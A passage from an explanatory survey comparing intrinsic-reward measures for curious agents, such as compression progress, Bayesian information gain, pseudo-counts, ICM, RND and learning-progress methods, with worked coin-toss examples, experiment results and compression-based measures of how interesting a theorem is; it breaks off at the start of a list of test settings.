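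Compression progress does add a reason why a joke is less funny the second time and, in principle, a way to measure the resolution in bits. But it does not distinguish a joke from other neat discoveries. Suppose the sentence instead listed the "Four Big S's" as sitting, standing, sleeping and walking. The reader can again recover a missing word, "strolling", and saves about as many bits as before, so Schmidhuber's formula assigns about the same reward to both sentences. Yet hardly anyone would laugh at the new one. The original is funnier because the missing word is rude. Raskin's theory allows for this difference through the opposition between a respectable reading and an obscene one.

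#### Why people may prefer works that set the pace

Looks's other caveat is that Schmidhuber's ideal agent gives early and late rewards equal weight. Experiments suggest that people and many animals instead discount a reward r that is t units of time away to roughly r/(1 + t), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting.

This can reverse their preferences. Suppose someone can have 6 units of pleasure after five minutes or 10 units after seven. At the start, these are worth 6/6 = 1 and 10/8 = 1.25, so the person plans to wait for the larger reward. Five minutes later, they are worth 6 and 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the person takes the smaller one. An agent that discounts exponentially, by the same factor for each unit of time, would never switch this way.

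Reading the last page of a detective novel too early is an example of what Looks calls premature satiation. He proposes that people get the most aesthetic reward from works that prevent it. A film reveals its plot at a fixed rate, whereas a viewer has to decide how to explore a complicated painting. People may therefore prefer the film even if a perfectly patient viewer could learn more from the painting. Looks relies on earlier evidence for hyperbolic discounting but has no experiment on art, so this remains a conjecture. If he is right, the order and timing of discoveries matter as well as their total size.

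### How interesting is a theorem?

Mathematics allows a more exact test, because statements and proofs in a formal language have definite lengths. Several recent proposals measure how interesting a theorem is by how much it compresses.

Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, suggested that an AI system looking for new theorems should aim for a library that takes few bits to write down but from which many provable statements follow in at most k steps. A new theorem is useful if it improves this trade-off. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" gains nothing, because the result is about as long as the hundred separate statements. Nobody can compute this objective exactly, so they suggested a substitute based on how, and how often, a theorem is used. They reported no experiments.

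Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues' *Compression is all you need* (2026) measured how much compression mathematicians already achieve. They studied Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics in the language Lean, and replaced every named definition and theorem with its contents until only primitive symbols remained. The longest entry expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Each extra layer of definitions roughly doubled the expanded length, while the median written length stayed at about 50 to 120 tokens at almost every depth. They propose treating an enormous proof of a short statement as a sign that the statement is interesting. This sign can mislead, since one seven-token abbreviation in their data expands to 10⁴⁸ symbols merely because it refers to something many layers deep.

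*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) expresses the idea as the ratio of the complexity of a theorem's simplest proof to the length of its statement. A 10-symbol theorem whose simplest proof has 10,000 symbols has a ratio of 1,000, and anyone who quotes the theorem avoids writing out the proof.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether mathematicians single out such theorems. It compared several measures with the choices of Mathlib's contributors, who had marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files. The table gives the probability that each measure ranks a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same subfield. Guessing would score 50%.

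| Measure | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 58.1% |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 68.5% |
| Length of the longest chain of results beneath the theorem | 72.5% |
| Language model's rating of the statement | 75.9% |
| All features available once the theorem is proved | 78.3% |
| Those features and the language model together | 81.3% |

The ratio of proof length to statement length is clearly informative, but it misses a good deal. Gangloff notes that a routine calculation can have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. Later use, the substitute that Bengio and Whitammer suggested, did worst and added nothing to the features available at the start. With definitions, later use did better, scoring 67.7% against 60.9% for the features available at the start. Mathematicians seem to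 value a definition for what it lets them do, which is closer to the compression account.

Contributors may also mark a theorem as a main result without finding it interesting, because they follow conventions about what a file's introduction should list. Still, they made these choices independently of any theory of compression, so the choices are a fairer test than examples picked to illustrate one.

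Compression can also suggest what to add to a library. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) describes running a compression program on proofs in Metamath, another formal library. In each of 18 topics, the program found new lemmas that were used often enough to be worth considering for the library. However, part of the saving came from many lemmas that were each used very few times.

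Human authors leave some of the available compression unused. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), Mathlib achieves 73% of the compression available in its proofs, and code from human research projects achieves 61%. AI-written proofs have two to four times as much available compression as Mathlib's, mostly because they are longer and rely more on repetitive automated steps. Among proofs without automation, OpenAI's still have 1.5 times as much as Mathlib's.

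A rival approach learns the measure of interestingness instead of fixing it in advance. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), a language model wrote and revised programs that scored mathematical concepts, and a search kept the programs that led to the discovery of more concepts. The resulting programs worked better than hand-written ones in elementary number theory and finite fields.

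Unlike Schmidhuber's interestingness, most of these measures do not depend on what a particular mathematician knows. A theorem's ratio of proof to statement stays the same however familiar the theorem becomes, so it is closer to his notion of beauty than to beauty's rate of change. Bengio and Whitammer also suggested a measure that does involve a learner. They would train the learner on a library of theorems and proofs, then use withheld parts of Mathlib to test how well it guesses whether unseen statements are provable. The improvement after adding a new theorem would be a form of learning progress.

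## The case for information gain as the reward

Compression progress rewards an agent for describing its history in fewer bits. A Bayesian would instead reward it for what it learns about the world. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about how its environment works, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. On this view, a curious agent should seek the observations likely to change those probabilities most.

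Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trace the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 proposed a measure of the information an experiment provides. Suppose a blood test comes back positive half the time, whatever the patient has. Its result is as hard to predict as a coin toss, but the test provides no information by this measure because neither result would change the diagnosis.

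### Scoring a coin toss

Let p(x) be the probability that a learner gives an observation x beforehand, and p′(x) the probability that it would give x on the next occasion, having learned from it once. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, w(θ) for the learner's beliefs about them before the observation, and w′(θ) for its beliefs afterwards. Then:

- surprisal = −ln p(x)
- prediction gain = ln p′(x) − ln p(x)
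- information gain = D(w′‖w) = ∫ w′(θ) ln [w′(θ)/w(θ)] dθ

Natural logarithms give the results in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a learner is about to see a coin tossed and considers every value of θ, the coin's probability of heads, from 0 to 1 equally likely. It expects heads with probability 1/2. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule changes the learner's beliefs from the flat density 1 to the density 2θ, which gives more weight to coins biased towards heads. Its probability of heads on the next toss rises to 2/3. The surprisal is ln 2, the prediction gain is ln(4/3), and the information gain is ln 2 − 1/2.

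| Measure | Heads on the first toss | Heads after 100 heads and 100 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Inverse pseudo-count | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Prediction gain | 0.288 | 0.0049 |
| Information gain | 0.193 | 0.0025 |

After 200 tosses, the learner is nearly sure that the coin is close to fair. Another head is as surprising as the first, but the learner learns almost nothing about the coin from it. An agent rewarded for information gain would have turned to something else long before this point.

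The table also includes the pseudo-count, a number of past sightings inferred from how far one more sighting raises the model's probability. A rise from 1/2 to 2/3 is what a simple tally would show on going from one head in two tosses to two in three, so the pseudo-count is 1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, proved that the last three rows always come in this order:

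information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/pseudo-count.

For the coin, prediction gain equals information gain plus the divergence between the learner's beliefs after one head and its beliefs after a second. On the first toss, information gain is 0.193 nats and the divergence is 0.095, so prediction gain is 0.288.

The theorem requires the learner to predict with a weighted mixture of models, as a Bayesian does, and no model in the mixture may give an observation a lower probability after seeing it. Models that each assume a fixed coin bias meet the second condition because their predictions never change. A neural network trained by gradient descent may not meet it, for instance if it is learning from other data at the same time. Its prediction gain can then be negative, whereas information gain never is.

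An agent that adds only its immediate information gain to its external reward may stop exploring too soon. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N, where N counts visits, cannot guarantee near-optimal external reward in every environment. Bellemare and colleagues combine this result with the ordering, which implies that information gain shrinks at least that fast. A bonus of one over the square root of the pseudo-count would still be about 0.1 after the 200 tosses, forty times the information gain. Bellemare and colleagues also cite a 2013 proof by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter that maximising the sum of all future information gains does lead to optimal behaviour, even though maximising the immediate gain does not.

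### From a reward to a plan

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber brought the measure into reinforcement learning in 1995 by rewarding an agent for changes in a predictor's probabilities. *VASE* (2019) credits them with the field's first use of what Itti and Baldi, studying human eye movements, later called Bayesian surprise. It also objects to Bayesian surprise as an account of surprise in people, because the measure can be calculated only after the learner has updated its beliefs, whereas neural recordings show an immediate response. A short delay in a reward does little harm, so the objection matters more to psychologists than to engineers.

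The 1995 reward scores an observation after the fact. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how an agent should choose its actions in advance. The best immediate experiment is not always the best choice, since a corridor with nothing in it may lead to a laboratory. They therefore defined a curiosity value for taking action a after history h with τ actions left:

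q_τ(h, a) = g(a | h) + E[max over a′ of q_{τ−1}(hao, a′)].

Here g(a | h) is the information the agent expects to gain from the action itself, and hao is the history extended by the action and the observation o that follows. The second term is the value of the position the agent will then be in. With one action left, only the first term remains, and the agent can calculate the values backwards from that point. Sun and colleagues proved that always taking the highest-valued action maximises the total information the agent expects to gain over its life.

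Using information gain as the reward differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because information gains do not add up as rewards do. Suppose the coin lands heads and then tails. The first toss moves the learner's beliefs by 0.193 nats and the second by 0.265, a sum of 0.458. Yet the beliefs end up only 0.125 nats from where they started, closer than after the first toss, because tails undid much of what heads had suggested. The sum is correct only as an average over outcomes the agent has not yet seen. An agent can therefore use it for planning, but the total it has collected can greatly overstate how far its beliefs have moved.

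Individual scores are also noisy. In the simulations in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), the surprisal and Bayesian surprise of single observations fluctuated erratically whether a system was exploring informatively or receiving only noise. A designer therefore cannot tell from a few scores whether an agent is exploring well.

Exact planning soon becomes impossible. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 40¹⁰ sequences, or about ten thousand trillion. Planning over an endless future also makes the total information gain infinite, even for a single coin, because the information in T tosses grows in proportion to log T. Sun and colleagues discount later gains to keep the total finite, but show that it is still infinite if the amount left to learn in the environment grows fast enough.

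The agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter applies the same aim to a mixture of all computable environments, like the one AIXI uses. *AIXIjs* (2017) compares a small working version with two agents that seek entropy, which is close to seeking surprisal. In one test, a tile next to the starting square of a grid emitted random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch it and explored nothing else, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. The noise caused this difference. Both kinds of agent are optimal in the long run if the environment is deterministic, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

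An agent that also has a task needs a way to decide when to stop exploring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which starts exploratory expeditions with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from them. Exploration falls to zero as the expected information does, so the designer need not choose a schedule for phasing it out.

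### VIME: information gain in a neural network

To calculate information gain exactly, a learner must apply Bayes' rule to every hypothesis, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates the learner's beliefs instead. Its world model represents each weight as a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, rather than as a single number. A larger standard deviation means more uncertainty about the weight. When a new observation arrives, the system estimates how the means and standard deviations would change, and a short formula gives the divergence between the old and new curves. The agent receives this divergence, scaled by the factor η, as an intrinsic reward added to any external reward.

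Training the network fully on every observation would be slow, so VIME estimates the change with a single step that uses the curvature of the divergence. It then divides the estimate by a typical recent value, which makes the reward relative. Once the network has learned everything it can, all observations should produce about the same reward, so the reward no longer favours any action.

Houthooft and colleagues first tested VIME on three simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. A car had to escape from a valley, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and a cheetah-like robot had to run five units forward. The agent received a reward of +1 only when it succeeded. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its movements almost never reached a goal, and an agent rewarded for prediction error also did badly. Over ten runs per task, the agent with VIME usually reached the goal. VIME also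 helped on most tasks where the external reward was frequent. It made no difference when following the external reward alone already led to the best policy, and the agent neglected the task when η was too large.

These results show that an approximate information gain can guide exploration in continuous movement, where an agent cannot count visits. However, the largest task described the world with 33 numbers, far fewer than a camera image contains. The experiments also did not include a source of pure noise, so they did not test information gain's main advantage over surprisal. Later methods often use a substitute that takes less computation. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes it as training several predictors and rewarding the agent where their predictions vary most.

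### Where compression progress differs

The two rewards can differ greatly, as the earlier example of a thousand binary symbols shows. The table below compares Schmidhuber's reward with a learner's information gain for each sequence. The learner starts with the same flat beliefs about a coin's bias as before, treats the sequence as a thousand tosses, and updates once at the end. The fair coin is assumed to land heads about half the time.

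| Source of the symbols | Compression progress (bits) | Information gain about the bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation of 0 and 1 | 980 | 3.9 |
| 90% 0s and 10% 1s, in random order | 526 | 4.7 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 3.9 |

For the uneven source, the information gain is close to the 5 bits that the compressor needed to encode the bias. Information gain measures how much the learner found out about the source, while compression progress measures how many bits that knowledge saves over the whole history. Under compression progress, a fact that explains a million old observations therefore gives a far larger reward than one that explains ten.

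The ranking reverses for a fair coin. A casino inspector would pay to learn that a coin is fair. Information gain rewards this discovery, but compression progress does not, because the compressor already stored each toss in 1 bit and the discovery doesn't reduce that.

Compression progress also counts the length of the model, so memorising a page of random digits earns nothing. An agent rewarded for information gain may instead treat each digit as an unknown fact about its environment and earn log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits by reading it. Information gain can therefore keep an agent reading a library of random digits, even though it would not keep the agent watching fresh static on a television. A Bayesian can reply that the digits are facts about the world, but neither measure of information determines whether an agent should value knowing them.

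Compression progress and information gain can be nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly. Houthooft and colleagues measured description length with a code that also counts how far the weights have moved from their starting distribution. If the learner's approximate beliefs match the exact ones, compression progress under this code is D(w‖w′), while information gain is D(w′‖w). On the coin's first toss, compression progress is 0.307 nats and information gain is 0.193. After 200 tosses, both are 0.0025. Houthooft and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rewards in their experiments, which is consistent with this because one observation usually changes a network's beliefs very little. The differences in the table above are large because the learner there learns from a thousand symbols at once and its code stores a single best estimate of the bias.

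#### The digits of π

The coin learner got no more reward from strict alternation than it would from a fair coin, because its only hypotheses were about the coin's bias. Schmidhuber illustrates the same limitation with π, whose digits look random to a purely statistical predictor. A learner that predicts each digit from the previous five has 100,000 contexts, and in each it finds that all ten digits are about equally likely. Its information gain then falls towards zero, so the agent stops studying π, as it would stop studying static. It would still need 3.32 million bits to store a million digits, although a program of perhaps a thousand bits can print them all.

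The problem here is the choice of hypotheses, not information gain. A Bayesian learner can include computer programs among its hypotheses, as AIXI does. If it gives a thousand-bit program for π an initial weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, every correctly predicted digit makes that program ten times as likely relative to the hypothesis that the digits are random. After about 300 digits, the program becomes the more likely of the two, and the learner's beliefs change dramatically. Sun and colleagues mention that algorithmic notions such as compression distance could extend their theory, but they use only probabilities for simplicity.

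No computer can run that ideal learner. A real agent has to search for the program, and may find it long after storing the digits. Schmidhuber's formula rewards that discovery even without a new observation. Information gain, as defined above, gives no reward for it, because an exact Bayesian works out all the consequences of its data at once and changes its beliefs only when new data arrive. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe progress without new data using a version of Kolmogorov complexity that limits running time. As the limit rises, the shortest known description of the same data can shrink.

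The strongest reason to prefer compression progress for an agent with limited computing power is that it rewards what the agent learns by thinking further about data it already has. This matters particularly in mathematics, where new results come from such thinking. A designer could extend the Bayesian reward to include changes of belief that come from further calculation, but it would then no longer measure how much the agent had learned about its environment from an observation.

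### Can a model's predictions supply the reward?

VIME needs access to a network's weights. Large sequence models could offer a method that takes less computation, because they can learn in context, adapting their predictions to the examples in their input without changing their weights. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether such a model's predictions are enough to calculate information gain. They assume a model that has trained on many environments, so that its predictions match those of an exact Bayesian who knows how common each kind of environment is. The model then stays fixed while a separate policy learns to explore.

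They first proved that, on average,

surprisal = information gain + entropy of the noise,

where the last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked. On the coin's first toss, the average noise entropy over all possible biases is 0.5 nats. Adding the information gain of 0.193 gives the surprisal of 0.693. After 200 tosses, noise accounts for nearly all of it. The formula explains both why surprisal works well in deterministic worlds, where the noise term is zero, and why it leads to the noisy-TV problem elsewhere.

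Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no formula using finitely many of the model's predicted probabilities can remove the noise term exactly in every environment. Their proof uses a world that switches between two states with an unknown probability at each step. Suppose one learner knows that this probability is 0.25, while another knows only that it is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal chances. Both predict a switch with probability 0.25, but the first has nothing to learn from the next step and the second expects to gain 0.063 nats. A reward calculated from that one prediction has the same average for both learners, so it must be wrong for at least one. Observing more steps would distinguish these two learners, but for any finite number of steps there is another pair that agrees on every prediction and differs in expected information gain.

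The theorem rules out an exact formula but does not rule out a good approximation. In this construction, the discrepancy shrinks as the reward covers more steps, because matching more predictions forces the average noise entropies closer together. One practical difficulty is that prediction gain requires a second prediction for the previous situation, made with the model's new beliefs, while a sequence model normally gives a prediction only for its current situation.

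Elmoznino and colleagues therefore proposed a reward based on later observations. It is calculated by hiding one observation from the model's input, measuring how much worse the model predicts everything that follows, and adding up the differences. On average, this reward equals information gain, plus an error from the direct influence of one state on the next, minus an error that disappears as the sequence of later observations grows. The first error remains, so a robot that knows a building perfectly can still earn a reward by riding a faulty lift that stops at random floors. Seeing the floor number helps it predict the next view, but teaches it nothing about how the building works. Scoring only the distant future would remove this error, but only in the limit of an infinitely long gap followed by infinitely many observations.

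#### A positive result for experiments

Both difficulties disappear when each result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown facts, not on the previous result, as in repeated coin tosses and many laboratory experiments. The model can then calculate prediction gain from how likely the same result would be if the agent repeated the action. On average, information gain is at least as large as the forward-looking reward and no larger than prediction gain.

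The coin illustrates both bounds. If only one more toss follows the first, the forward-looking reward averages 0.057 nats, well below the information gain of 0.193 nats, but it approaches the information gain as more tosses follow. Prediction gain starts at 0.288 nats. The amount by which it exceeds information gain shrinks with experience, but information gain shrinks too, and after 200 tosses prediction gain is still about twice as large. This is why Elmoznino and colleagues expect the forward-looking reward to be more accurate over long sequences.

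They tested the rewards in three settings of this kind:

- **An unknown surface.** The agent made up to 26 measurements on a square divided into 64 tiles, half with almost no noise and half with a noise variance of 5.
- **Mastermind.** It had eight guesses to identify a code of seven pegs in six colours, one of 279,936 possibilities.
- **Alchemy.** It had five steps to discover how 6 potions transformed 108 types of stone.

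Mastermind and Alchemy also had noisy versions, in which one colour or type of stone produced random effects.

Surprisal did about as well as the other rewards without noise, but with noise it did worse than choosing actions at random in all three settings. In the surface task, the policy trained on surprisal got better at finding surprising measurements, while the data it collected became less useful for predicting the rest of the surface. Policies trained on prediction gain or the forward-looking reward avoided the noisy tiles and matched a policy trained directly on the final test score. Both rewards also worked well in noisy Mastermind, and the forward-looking reward did best in noisy Alchemy. Where an exact Bayesian calculation was possible, the results were similar whether the predictions came from that calculation or from a trained 12-layer model.

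The experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold, but none of the three settings tests what happens when one state influences the next. The models had also been trained on the same family of environments that the policies explored. A curious policy may seek out sequences that are rare in random training data, where the model's predictions are less reliable. Large language models cover many more environments, but Elmoznino and colleagues warn that their probabilities are often a poor match for a Bayesian's. Errors that affect a prediction equally with and without the hidden observation cancel out in the forward-looking reward, but not in surprisal, which gives extra reward wherever the model predicts badly.

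## The case for prediction error, novelty and measured learning progress

Compression progress and information gain take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, and an agent that learns a video game from the screen may need a reward for each of two billion frames. Many engineers therefore reward prediction error or novelty, which a neural network can estimate in a single pass, and argue that agents explore well enough with these signals.

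In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues mentioned learning progress as a possible remedy for agents' attraction to noise, but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues also judged that such measures required too much computation to scale. Methods for estimating learning progress published since 2025 have weakened this objection, and the disagreement now depends more on how much of what an agent sees is unpredictable.

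### Counting situations that never repeat

A bonus of 1/√N, where N counts visits, works when an agent can list its situations. In a video game, almost every frame differs from all earlier ones by a few pixels, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a density model, a model that gives each frame a probability based on the frames before it. The calculation has four steps:

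1. The model gives the new frame a probability ρ.
2. It trains on the frame once and gives it a new probability ρ′.
3. The system asks what tally would have produced the same rise, with ρ = N̂/n̂ before the frame and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1) after it. The solution is N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).
4. The agent receives a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01).

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94 out of a total of 97, and the bonus is 0.036. A frame the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

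Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of visits. It was only a fraction of that number, but an exploration bonus mainly has to rank states correctly by how often they have been visited.

Pseudo-counts are closely related to learning progress. For a frame with a very small probability, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 1/(e^PG − 1), where PG is the prediction gain in nats. The bonus is therefore larger when the model has learned more from the frame. This gives pseudo-counts some protection against static. Suppose a model learns the frequency of black and white separately for each of 200 pixels, and the agent watches 20,000 frames of static. No frame has repeated, so an ordinary count would still be zero.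 But the model's prediction gain has fallen to about 0.01, which makes the pseudo-count about 100 and cuts the bonus to a tenth of its value at a count of one.

The density model must never lower a frame's probability after seeing it. It must also learn more slowly over time, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out. A simple tally does this automatically.

### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

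Pathak and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent predicts. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The leaves act like a noisy TV, because the agent can never predict where each one will be, and they make no difference to it. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) tries to leave such things out:

1. An encoder turns the frames before and after an action into two lists of numbers, called features.
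2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. The system trains the encoder and the inverse model together to improve this guess.
3. A forward model predicts the second list from the first list and the action.
4. The agent receives (η/2)·‖predicted features − actual features‖², where η is a scaling factor.

The position of the leaves does not help the inverse model, so the encoder has no reason to represent it.

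In a nine-room maze built in the game Doom, an agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest, which was up to about 350 steps away by the best route. Agents with ICM reached the vest after far fewer interactions than agents without ICM. In Super Mario Bros., agents with no reward from the game learned to cross a good part of the first level, and then explored later levels faster than agents that started from scratch.

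Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, argue that this filter can discard useful information and keep noise. For example, a falling agent cannot affect what it sees, so the encoder may discard a clue that would matter after the agent lands. The encoder may also keep noise, because training gives it no incentive to include noise but does not penalise it for doing so.

### A random network as a novelty detector

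Burda and colleagues listed four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find a good fit. Only a lack of examples is a clear reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) removes randomness and lack of capacity as causes of error by giving the agent an artificial prediction problem that always has an answer.

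The system creates a target network with random weights and never changes them. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's frames to reproduce the target's output. The agent's bonus is the predictor's remaining error, which is small for frames like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits, the predictor trained mostly on zeros, plus some examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

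RND takes little computation, but Blad and colleagues object that the bonus can be used only once. If an agent visits a difficult region before it has the skills to learn anything there, the predictor becomes familiar with the region anyway, so the agent has no reason to return when it is ready.

### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

In 2016, when most published agents scored close to zero on this game, the agent with pseudo-counts learned to reach 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run scored 6,600 points. In 2018, an RND agent without access to the game's score consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. When agents were also given the score, the best one often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first to beat the average human at this game without demonstrations or access to the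 game's internal state. Most of their runs used nearly two billion frames.

The bonus contributed to this success, but so did Burda and colleagues' decision to let the intrinsic return continue past "game over". If a player tries a dangerous jump to reach a secret room and fails, they lose only the time needed to get back, so treating death as the end of all future discovery makes an agent too cautious. Agents trained with the continuing return found more rooms.

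*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same agent. Pseudo-counts matched the newer bonuses and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames. The comparison used RND's bonus without the other techniques from the 2018 work, and those techniques had mattered a great deal. Much of the apparent progress from one bonus to the next had therefore come from changes to the rest of the agent.

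Later systems have beaten all these scores. In 2019 Go-Explore, which saves promising situations and returns to them before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000 points, though it relied on restoring saved states of the game. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Agent57 still used RND, which takes little compute, to measure long-term novelty, alongside a memory of the current episode.

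### Adding a source of noise

Atari games contain little pure noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a 30 × 30 grid world in which half the grid is noise. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black and white pixels, which stays fixed on one side of the grid and changes at random on every visit on the other. The agent starts on the noisy side and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

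| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Novelty by number of visits to a cell | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |

Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the learnable half. RND's result depended on its input. Its artificial problem has a definite answer for every frame of static, but each frame is a new problem. When given the agent's position, which contains no noise, RND did slightly better than random movement. The poor result for counting visits is harder to explain, because the count also ignores the pixels. The cause may be how the agent learned from a constantly changing bonus. Random movement is unusually effective here because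 the grid has no walls.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) let agents control the noise in a simulation of a car in a valley. An extra control froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers when an agent switched it on. They then measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
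| Prediction error in ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Distance from remembered states (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |

ICM's filter does not remove this noise, because the agent triggers it. The random readings are good evidence of which action the agent took, so training pushes the encoder to represent them. Disagreement held up best in this group. Several models trained on the same noise all learn to predict its average, so their predictions stop differing. But training several models takes more compute than training one.

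Some agents that seek novelty avoid getting trapped by noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent rewarded through learned representations of how states follow one another in time. The agent covered all of a 256 × 256 grid that included a noisy region.

Better training would not remove the underlying problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose between inspecting the machine and keeping a display on. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, which shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Every policy that maximises discounted surprisal, or a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more, skips the inspection. If the reward is discounted information gain, the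 best policy is to inspect.

### Measuring improvement by region and by task

In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner proposed Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which tries to measure learning progress directly. It divides a robot's possible situations and actions into regions and tracks the prediction error in each. As in Schmidhuber's 1991 system, the robot is rewarded when its error falls. The reward is the region's earlier average error minus its recent average. A robot is therefore rewarded for pushing a ball while its prediction error is falling, but gets nothing for watching a flickering light if its error stays high.

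Averaging over a region removes much of the noise in single errors. It also delays the reward, because the robot needs enough earlier and recent attempts to compare. The result also depends on how the regions are drawn, since a region that includes both the ball and the light could hide progress on the ball.

Manuel Lopes and colleagues brought the idea into model-based reinforcement learning in 2012 by replacing the visit counts in existing exploration methods with an empirical estimate of how much the model was still improving. After ten visits each to a simple room and a complicated one, the counts are equal, but measured progress can show that the model has finished learning only the simple room. Bellemare and colleagues later generalized the relationship that Lopes and colleagues had found between average prediction gain and visit counts.

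In 2017, Alex Graves and colleagues introduced complexity gain, the measure closest to compression progress, and used it to choose training tasks for a neural network. Their network, like VIME's, represents each weight as a bell curve. Training minimises the combined code length of the weights and the data, as in the two-part code. Complexity gain is the increase, after a training step, in the number of bits needed to encode the weights. If that number rises from 5,000 to 5,012, the gain is 12 bits.

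Complexity gain rewards a longer model, but training should add 12 bits to the weights only if this saves more than 12 bits on the data. An increase is therefore a sign that the network has found a regularity worth storing, and noise should produce no increase. Schmidhuber's reward would be the net saving, whereas complexity gain measures only the bits added to the weights. Graves and colleagues also tested gains in prediction accuracy, and reported that choosing tasks by progress sometimes halved the training time. Their learner picked from a fixed list of tasks, so it did not have to search for data as an exploring agent does.

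### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du designed Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) to measure progress on single observations of raw images. Its dynamics model predicts the next observation, and its error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update.

1. After each action, the system calculates the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error.
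2. It stores this number in a short queue with the observation and action that led to it.
3. At regular intervals it trains the dynamics model on past experience and the error model on the queue, which holds errors from before the update.
4. The agent's reward is the error model's estimate minus the actual logarithm of the current error.

If the error model predicts a squared error of 0.04 and the updated dynamics model's actual squared error is 0.02, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. On pure noise, the predicted and actual errors soon match on average, so the reward falls to about zero.

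The logarithm connects this reward to code length. If prediction errors follow a bell curve whose variance equals the squared error, then halving the squared error saves half a bit for each number predicted. LPM therefore approximates the bits saved on the current observation. It leaves out older observations and the length of the model, which Schmidhuber's formula includes.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality is weaker than that because it allows a large reward for a small gain. They also prove that comparing the current error with one particular earlier model's error, instead of an expected error, can give a negative reward when the learner has gained information.

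They tested the method in five main settings:

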